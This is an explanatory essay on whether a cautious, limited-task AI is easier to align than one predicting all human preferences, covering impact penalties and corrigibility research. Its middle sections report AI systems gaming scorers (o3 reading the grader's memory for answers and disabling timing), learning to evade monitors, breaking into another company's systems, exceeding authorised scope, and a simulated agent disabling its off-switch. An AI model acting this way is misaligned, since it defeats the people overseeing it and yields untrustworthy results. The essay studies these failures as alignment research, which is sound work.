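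The paper's main finding is that models and people often give different moral grounds for their verdicts. This matters most on new questions. Suppose a manager and a model both reject bandages made with forced labour, the manager because forced labour is cruel and the model because it is illegal. Their verdicts will differ when an order comes from a country where forced labour is legal.

Models can also be overconfident. In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world said whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto put the same kind of dilemma to language models in 2024. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the larger ones came close to people's overall preferences but exaggerated them, giving nearly the same answer every time on questions that divided people. A pseudo-genie with this fault would fail to ask when it should. The models in that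 study are old, but the digital twins, which ran on newer ones, also varied less than the people they simulated.

There is strong evidence that people can get ordinary moral judgements from GPT-4 on questions with a clear majority answer. The evidence is weaker for questions on which people disagree, and for the reasons behind people's verdicts.

### Models that cheat and say that users would object

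In a later thread Barnett made the stronger claim that chat models not only understand instructions but carry them out as people intend. A critic replied that he had always expected this from AI systems too weak to seize power. He cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a machine whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While the machine is weak, it can do this only by pleasing him in ordinary ways. Once it is capable enough, it finds that putting electrodes in his brain works better. The machine never has to pretend, because the goal behind its terrible behaviour is the same one that made it behave well earlier.

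Barnett agreed that safety might break down at higher levels of intelligence, but he still counted GPT-4's behaviour as good news. The critic partly agreed. Before language models, nobody knew whether machines would learn about the world before they learned to pursue goals, and he thought this order made alignment easier to work on. He also pointed out that the models of the time were only "a tiny bit agentic", meaning they hardly pursued goals of their own over many steps.

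Developers have since trained models to work through long tasks, and METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has found that some of them cheat. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3, an OpenAI model. In one, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. o3's program searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, which the software had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled a step the scorer needed to time the program properly.

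METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in all 21 runs. The rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function there. The counts include failed attempts to cheat, and METR thinks it may have missed many others.

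METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program matched what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. That is only one plan, and on some other tasks o3 consistently answered that its cheating did match the user's intention. Answering "no" afterwards also doesn't show that o3 considered the user's wishes when it made the plan. But OpenAI let METR check a small sample of o3's written reasoning, which described the cheating in much the same terms as its output, so o3 hadn't found the trick by accident.

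Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR added various instructions to the task on which o3 always cheated, and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to cheat.

| Added instruction | Plans to cheat, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 |
| Please do not cheat | 16 |
| Please do not reward hack | 14 |
| Take no shortcuts, because the result will help Alzheimer's research | 14 |

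With 20 runs each, differences of two or three could easily be due to chance. The result may also be specific to this task. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four other scenarios and found that small changes to the prompt had a large effect. METR adds that o3 may have treated the tasks as a game that allowed clever tricks, and that even the Alzheimer's version probably looked contrived. People who did METR's tasks had a financial incentive to cheat, but METR knows of only one who cheated in the same way.

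This evidence partly supports both sides. o3 correctly described its own plan as wrong, which supports Barnett's claim that people can get a model to report what users want, but it also supports his critics' point that a model can give the correct answer and still do something else. Older systems that cheated, such as a program that drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, had no representation of what their designers wanted, so ignorance can explain their behavior but not o3's.

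### Why a model acts against what it knows

METR thinks the cheating most likely comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that software scores automatically. If a trick raises the score, training makes the trick more common, regardless of what the model would say about it if asked. On this account, the developers gave the system the wrong function to maximise, which is the old problem of specifying values, even though the model's own judgment was a better guide to their intentions. Barnett could reasonably say that the developers should have used that judgment. Soares could answer that a system trained hard to satisfy it would learn to exploit its errors.

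*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grading software preferred, then observed what the model did when people's instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so as its original training progressed. The report comes from MIRI, which has a side in this dispute, but MIRI did not run the experiment.

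The report also includes evidence that the behaviour continued in 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. The software company Cursor reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that the model had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful ones. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. METR's newer assessments also measure the gap between knowing and acting. Its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) grades incidents by how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond what the user had intended.

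It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. On a second benchmark, more capable models also cheated more, except for Claude models, and on a third they cheated less. So cheating isn't a simple consequence of intelligence, and differences in training probably matter a lot.

In an Anthropic experiment that Rogero describes, a model that had learned to cheat also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The coverage problem therefore affects what models do as well as what they predict.

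Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to get much worse. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training leaves a system with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores, and that these drives will lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* treats the concern as serious, but less worrying for systems of intermediate ability, which might help people make later systems safe.

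Developers can use what a model knows by asking it, or another model, whether a plan matches the user's intention, and blocking the plan if the answer is no. This check would have stopped o3's plan for the fast program, but not the plans that o3 considered legitimate. Training the model to pass the check is riskier. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards it for cheating in ways the monitor can't detect, and OpenAI has observed models doing this. METR suggests using the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring software, then fixing the software instead of penalising the model.

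## Making a burrito: whether cautious, limited tasks are easier

Models misjudge unusual cases, and some act against human preferences they can predict, so developers might do better to give them more limited tasks. In 2015, Yudkowsky gave the example of a cautious system that makes a burrito without predicting what people would think of the long-term effects. He thought this was plausibly a lot easier than predicting people's preferences fully and correctly, "though still not easy".

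In the comments on Arbital, he described the alternative as a system whose predictions of harm are so good that nobody needs to check them. He thought there was a more than 50% chance that this would be much harder to build. But he acknowledged that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its designers specify, in which case the more ambitious system might be only 1% harder.

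Christiano objected that a system can't avoid harm without predicting what its user would call a harm. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted a blunter rule, under which the system would avoid needless effects of every kind and tell its user about the large ones, even if it avoided many harmless effects and asked many pointless questions.

Christiano also thought that all this asking would put the system at an enormous disadvantage. Suppose a person needs advice from three AI systems for each decision, and each of those systems needs a person to make another decision, which requires three more advisers. After four layers, one decision has become 121. Making a burrito avoids this problem because people can make decisions about lunch without advice, but planning the reorganisation of a city's hospitals might not.

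Yudkowsky and Christiano also compared the burrito-maker with different systems. Yudkowsky had in mind a system that works out by itself what is good for humanity in the long run, while Christiano had in mind an agent that predicts a person's next instruction, which needs to know far less. The burrito-maker could be much easier to build than Yudkowsky's alternative and no easier than Christiano's.

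### What the burrito-maker has to know

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* divides building a safe limited-task system into smaller problems. Four of them cover most of what Yudkowsky meant by caution, and all four require human input.

| Kind of caution | What people have to supply | What designers can define without them | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conservative concept | Examples of good burritos | A preference for simple, narrow categories | A contaminated burrito can look just like the examples |
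| Few side effects | A sense of which effects are harmful | A measure of how much the system changes | Some small changes are terrible and some large ones are harmless |
| Checking with the user | Answers | A rule for when to ask | The system doesn't notice that there is anything to ask |
| Not trying too hard | How good is good enough | A rule for when to stop | A plan to build a less restrained system also passes |

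A conservative concept is a simple category that includes as few things as possible. Suppose a system learns that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" fits, but "odd numbers from 3 to 19" also fits and is safer, because it leaves out everything far from the examples. Given twenty good burritos, a system with a conservative concept makes a twenty-first that closely resembles them, so nobody has to anticipate poisoned burritos and label one "bad".

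The difficulty is deciding what counts as a resemblance. A burrito with contaminated lettuce looks and weighs the same as a good one, so the system will rule it out only if it has information about where the lettuce came from. According to a comment on Arbital, a robotics team ran into a version of this problem when it trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot learned to hold the block far from the slot, at a point where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. As the commenter remembered it, the team fixed this by adding data on the position of the robot's joints.

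Christiano didn't think designers needed to build conservatism in. He argued that if people have a process that can reliably identify burritos, a system rewarded by that process will do best by making things that are definitely burritos. Yudkowsky doubted that making the object most likely to be a burrito would keep a system close to the examples. If the bad examples were all stale, the system might move so far away from staleness that the result no longer resembled a normal burrito. It might also produce a strange object whose appearance makes people certain that it is a burrito. Over-optimised language models seem to fail in much the same way as in the staleness example, by going too far in a direction that the labels rewarded. However, those models were maximising the score of a fixed predictor, while Christiano was assuming a judge that people could keep consulting.

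Conservatism also restricts a system to roughly what people have done before. A conservative planner would cook a burrito rather than assemble it with nanotechnology. This restriction doesn't matter for burritos, but it does for curing Alzheimer's disease, because there are no known cures to give the system as examples. The burrito is therefore a favourable example for conservatism, and Christiano pointed out that a conservative system would be at a significant disadvantage to one without such limits.

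### When to ask

Checking with the user helps when more than one simple concept fits the examples. Suppose an army photographs camouflaged tanks only on sunny days and empty forest only on cloudy ones. The labels fit "tanks", "sunny days" and "bright pixels", and brightness is by far the simplest. A system that assumes the simplest concept is correct will learn to detect brightness instead of tanks. A more careful system lists the simple concepts that fit the labels, finds a picture that fits some but not others, such as a tank on a cloudy day, and asks the user about it.

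Designers can define this procedure without knowing anything about tanks. But the system can only ask about differences it can detect. Yudkowsky's tenth barrel looks the same as the other nine from outside, so it wouldn't prompt a question.

Learning from the answers brings back the problem of the reporter that predicts what a person watching the camera would say. In one of Arbital's examples, a person presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry, and a system that pursued button presses might study her psychology and look for other ways to get her to press it. Similarly, a system that explains its plans could pick whichever explanation is most likely to win the user's consent, which would make her consent a weak check on those plans.

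### A measure of side effects

The hope behind limiting side effects is that "big effect" is a simpler idea than "bad effect". A system that avoids all big effects, or asks before causing them, also avoids the big ones that are bad. But a careless definition of "big" would be dangerous. Arbital warns that a system might minimise its effects by freezing everything in place, or by altering people's brains so they don't notice what it has done.

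Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, a measure based on what a system can still do. Accidents tend to interfere with many goals at once. Broken factory equipment, for example, is bad for every product it could have made. So a system that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has told it which one that is.

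The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the system learns how well it could do at each of them. It then pays a penalty for any action that changes those abilities, compared with doing nothing:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward that the system could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. The system maximises

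R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for its real task and λ sets how much the penalty matters. Dividing by the sum makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant.

Suppose a kitchen robot earns 1 point for a burrito made quickly and 0.9 for one made slowly. The quick way is to sweep some glasses off the counter to reach the tortillas. The robot has three auxiliary goals: polishing glasses, stacking plates and chopping vegetables.

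| Action | Task reward | Glasses | Plates | Vegetables | Penalty after dividing | Score if λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep the glasses off | 1 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 13/30 = 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Reach around them | 0.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 1/30 = 0.03 | 0.88 |

Without the penalty, the robot would break the glasses. With any λ between 0.25 and 27, it reaches around them, and with a higher λ it does nothing. Nobody had to specify that breaking glasses is bad, because broken glass on the floor makes all three auxiliary goals harder to achieve.

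The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because a system that dodges shutdown becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and Turner and colleagues wanted to discourage that. In five tiny simulated worlds, a version with a perfect model of its surroundings behaved well every time, and in one of them it left its own off-switch working. In one world, as few as five random goals were enough to produce good behavior.

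A simpler version, which learned by trial and error, disabled the off-switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step that the system stays on, and each later point counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because a system pursuing that goal would then disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1, even though disabling the switch lets the system run indefinitely instead of being shut down almost at once. The planning version avoided this mistake by simulating several more steps of doing nothing, but that only works if a system can predict what will happen during them.

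### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The player earns points for creating or removing certain cells. The grid also contains fragile green patterns that don't affect the score. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with those that would have been there if the player had done nothing.

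The system had a single auxiliary goal. To create it, the team trained a network to compress views of the game into one number, then rewarded the system for making that number high. This table compares the system with an ordinary one that had no penalty.

| Task | Points | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells in a still world | More | 28% as many |
| Create cells in a still world with more green patterns | Fewer | 63% as many |
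| Create cells while others appear at random | 11% more | 39% as many |
| Remove cells in a still world | About the same | About 75% as many |

This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's side. The system did much less damage to the green patterns even though no labels marked them as important, and it lost no points on three of the four tasks.

The results are less consistent than the table suggests, though. In another set of runs on the easiest task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects. The main tests used the same worlds as training, and side effects tended to increase when the team trained the systems on more worlds. More auxiliary goals had helped in the tiny worlds, but here using four or eight gave surprisingly poor results, which the team couldn't explain. Systems trained with a cruder penalty on any change to the starting state did less damage on two tasks, but they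 usually earned no points when the world was changing by itself.

### Which effects are bad

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives an example that supports Christiano. An AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for every kilogram of waste. It chooses a reaction that produces very little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. A larger penalty would eventually shut the plant down, and a smaller one wouldn't make the waste any safer, so someone has to tell the system which waste is harmful.

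Designers using attainable utility preservation can include such information by choosing auxiliary goals that reflect what people care about. But choosing goals that cover every situation brings back the original problem of specifying values. Lindner and colleagues regard this as unsolved.

Doing nothing is also a poor standard of comparison for some tasks. A car whose driver does nothing on a motorway will crash, and a cook who does nothing while oil heats on the stove will start a fire. Comparing the world with what it would have been if the system had never acted can also lead the system to undo its own work. In one simulated world, a robot gets a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the robot. For the same reason, a robot that makes a burrito would throw it away after earning its reward.

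Turner and colleagues prevent this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But their method also removes the incentive to undo harm. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The method penalizes the robot for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards.

Setting λ is difficult too. In the tiny worlds, it seemed possible to start with a high value and lower it until the system did something useful. But Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that lowering λ by one step takes the system from doing nothing to causing harm.

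An online critique of the method points out that a clever system might also evade the penalty by building a helper. The penalty covers only what the original system is able to do, so the helper can become arbitrarily powerful if it assists or obstructs the original just enough to keep those abilities the same. One reader replied that building a powerful helper would probably change the original's abilities a great deal, and so incur a large penalty. The critic thought a smart enough system would find a way to avoid this. No experiment in SafeLife could settle the question, because the player there can't build anything so capable.

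### Stopping when the burrito is made

Mild optimisation, Arbital's term for not trying too hard, means making one reasonable burrito and then stopping. This differs from having few side effects, because a system could try extremely hard to reduce its side effects to zero and find loopholes in the definition of a side effect.

Having a system accept any plan that is good enough does not rule out extreme plans, because the rule sets a minimum and no maximum. Suppose a plan must have at least a 95% chance of producing an edible burrito. Cooking one in the usual way has a 97% chance and passes, but so does building a second system that will do anything to guarantee burritos, which has a 99.99% chance. Designers could instead have the system choose at random from sensible plans, which makes any particular disaster unlikely, but they then need a source of sensible plans. For burritos, human cooks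 provide one. Nobody yet has a general rule for mild optimisation that also rules out building a less restrained helper.

### Whether deference is easier to learn

A system that has misunderstood its task is much less dangerous if people can still stop it. Arbital's list includes an abort button, which has to stop both the system and anything it has set in motion. Corrigibility, a system's disposition to let its operators correct it and shut it down, is also a much narrower target than everything people want.

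In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than human value, but that supervised learning would be very unlikely to find it. He thought that almost any detailed way of reasoning about how to achieve things leads away from deference. He compared a deferential superintelligence to one that believes 51 (3 × 17) is prime. Such a mind might have a fairly short description, but developers would be unlikely to get it by training a system on what people think would follow if 51 were prime, because a better reasoner has more ways to discover the mistake. He expected deference to be similarly fragile, so a system that learned it while weak might later reason its way out of it.

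If a simple target can be harder to learn than a complicated one, a short description isn't enough to show that a limited task like making a burrito is easier.

Christiano had argued the opposite in 2017. An agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences turns off when she presses the off button because she prefers that. Predicting this takes only a crude model of her, as does predicting that she doesn't want to be misled. He thought judging whether someone is being misled was easier than inventing the deception, so a smarter system should find the prediction easier. He also expected a roughly corrigible system to help people correct its remaining faults, so a range of initial behaviours would be good enough.

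He conceded that learned corrigibility is as vulnerable as any other learned behaviour when the learning is unreliable, so it can't be the only protection. A reader also objected that a system might move from one acceptable situation to the next until it reaches a disastrous one. His argument also depends on the system acting on its predictions. In METR's tests, o3 could identify its own plan as contrary to the user's intention, but it had been trained to get high scores rather than to act on predicted approval.

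### Proofs about shutdown

Formal work explains why an ordinary goal doesn't produce corrigibility. Suppose a burrito is worth 10 points to a system, and being shut down is worth a fixed number of points. If shutdown is worth less than 10, the system has a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button, and if it is worth more, the system has a reason to make them press it. At exactly 10, neither outcome scores higher, so the system has no reason to keep the button working.

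*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, set out several requirements of this kind and showed how difficult it is to find a goal that meets them all. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that no single reward function can guarantee all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of a certain class, if the system simply maximises its total reward. Among other features, these environments let the system shut itself down or replace all its future rewards with a constant more than twice the normal maximum. For example, if normal rewards never exceed 1 and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, honest work is worth at most 10, tampering with the rewards is worth at least 18, and shutdown is worth nothing.

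The theorem is a good reason not to rely on one reward for everything. It doesn't apply to designs that keep safety separate from the task, or to systems that don't maximise a total.

Another route is to make the system unsure what people want, so that it treats an attempt to shut it down as evidence that it has made a mistake. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that this works only if the system is already trying to do what is best for the person, which is an unsolved problem. The paper proposes a different method, meant to make any goal corrigible. Yudkowsky's comparison requires that developers can get a correctable system without first teaching it human values, and this method could allow that if it works in practice.

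However, revisions to the definitions keep making them depend on human judgement. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, researchers in 2023 added the requirements that shutting down should do no harm and that the system should tell people enough for them to know when to shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the requirements depend on the circumstances, since people may want different behaviour in different situations. It also drops the rule against the system encouraging people to shut it down, because a system about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage them. These changes are sensible, since a robot that obeys the shutdown button by freezing with a pan of burning oil in its hand is still dangerous. But someone has to specify which circumstances call for which behaviour, and that requires some of the predictions that Christiano thought unavoidable.

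### Corrigibility as the only goal

The researcher Max Harms proposes training a system whose only basic goal is corrigibility. Everything else it does, such as fetching groceries, would be a temporary task that its user can cancel. He expects this to remove the usual reason to resist shutdown.

An example from an online discussion of Harms's proposal shows how this differs from predicting preferences. Alice is sad today, and she often eats ice cream when she is sad. She sends her AI agent out for groceries, and a sale leaves it with money to spare. The agent predicts with fair confidence that she would want ice cream. A system that acts on predicted preferences would buy some, but Harms's system would leave the decision to Alice because she didn't ask for ice cream.

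Harms's system needs to know less about Alice to get this right, which supports Yudkowsky. But Harms also describes a corrigible agent fetching coffee that first checks that the cup won't burn anyone and that nobody will be upset if the coffee disappears, so it has to predict what people would mind. One critic argued that if corrigibility includes obedience, it inherits all the complexity of human preferences. Harms replied that obedience follows from something simpler, giving people the power to correct the agent's actions.

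It could help to train one model to be corrigible and another to satisfy preferences, then compare how well each behaves in new situations. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports Harms as saying that essentially no empirical work has followed from the proposal, not even a benchmark.

### Agents that exceed their orders

Companies now sell agents that carry out bounded orders, which provides some evidence about how well an order limits a system. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The problem was presumably serious, since companies don't lightly shelve a flagship product.

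Earlier agents had similar trouble. On one task, o3 planned to cheat about as often after METR asked it not to as before. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems also had an assignment with limits. In such cases an agent may do what its user asked for but also much that nobody asked for, and preventing this was supposed to be the manageable part of the burrito problem.

These failures show that giving a system a small task doesn't make it a limited system. An agent that can search widely for ways to finish a small job will find some that its user would never have allowed. The failures don't refute Yudkowsky, because he never claimed that a trained agent would stay within its orders just because it received them, and his burrito-maker is supposed to have its caution built in.

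### An order of difficulty

Predicting ordinary judgements with a clear majority answer is the easiest of these tasks, since models already do it well. Limiting damage during a familiar job in a small, well-understood setting is the next easiest, because a side-effect penalty and a few questions can prevent much of it. Keeping a capable agent within its orders over a long job is harder, and a leading developer with strong incentives to succeed has not yet managed it reliably. Keeping that agent corrigible as it becomes more intelligent is probably harder still, because it would have to respect its limits even when it could reason its way around them. Nobody has tested a method for this on a system that capable.

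Yudkowsky seems to be right to put full predictive coverage last, at least as far as learning goes. A system that had it would know which side effects people consider harmful, when they would want it to stop and which questions they would want it to ask. That includes nearly everything the cautious system needs to learn from people, and much more.

It is uncertain how much easier the burrito task is. The cautious system still needs part of that knowledge, as Christiano said. Either system must also act on what it knows for the knowledge to be useful. If getting a system to do this is most of the difficulty, making the burrito is almost as hard as aligning a system with the whole of human value, and Yudkowsky's figure of 1% may be closer to the truth than his "a lot easier".
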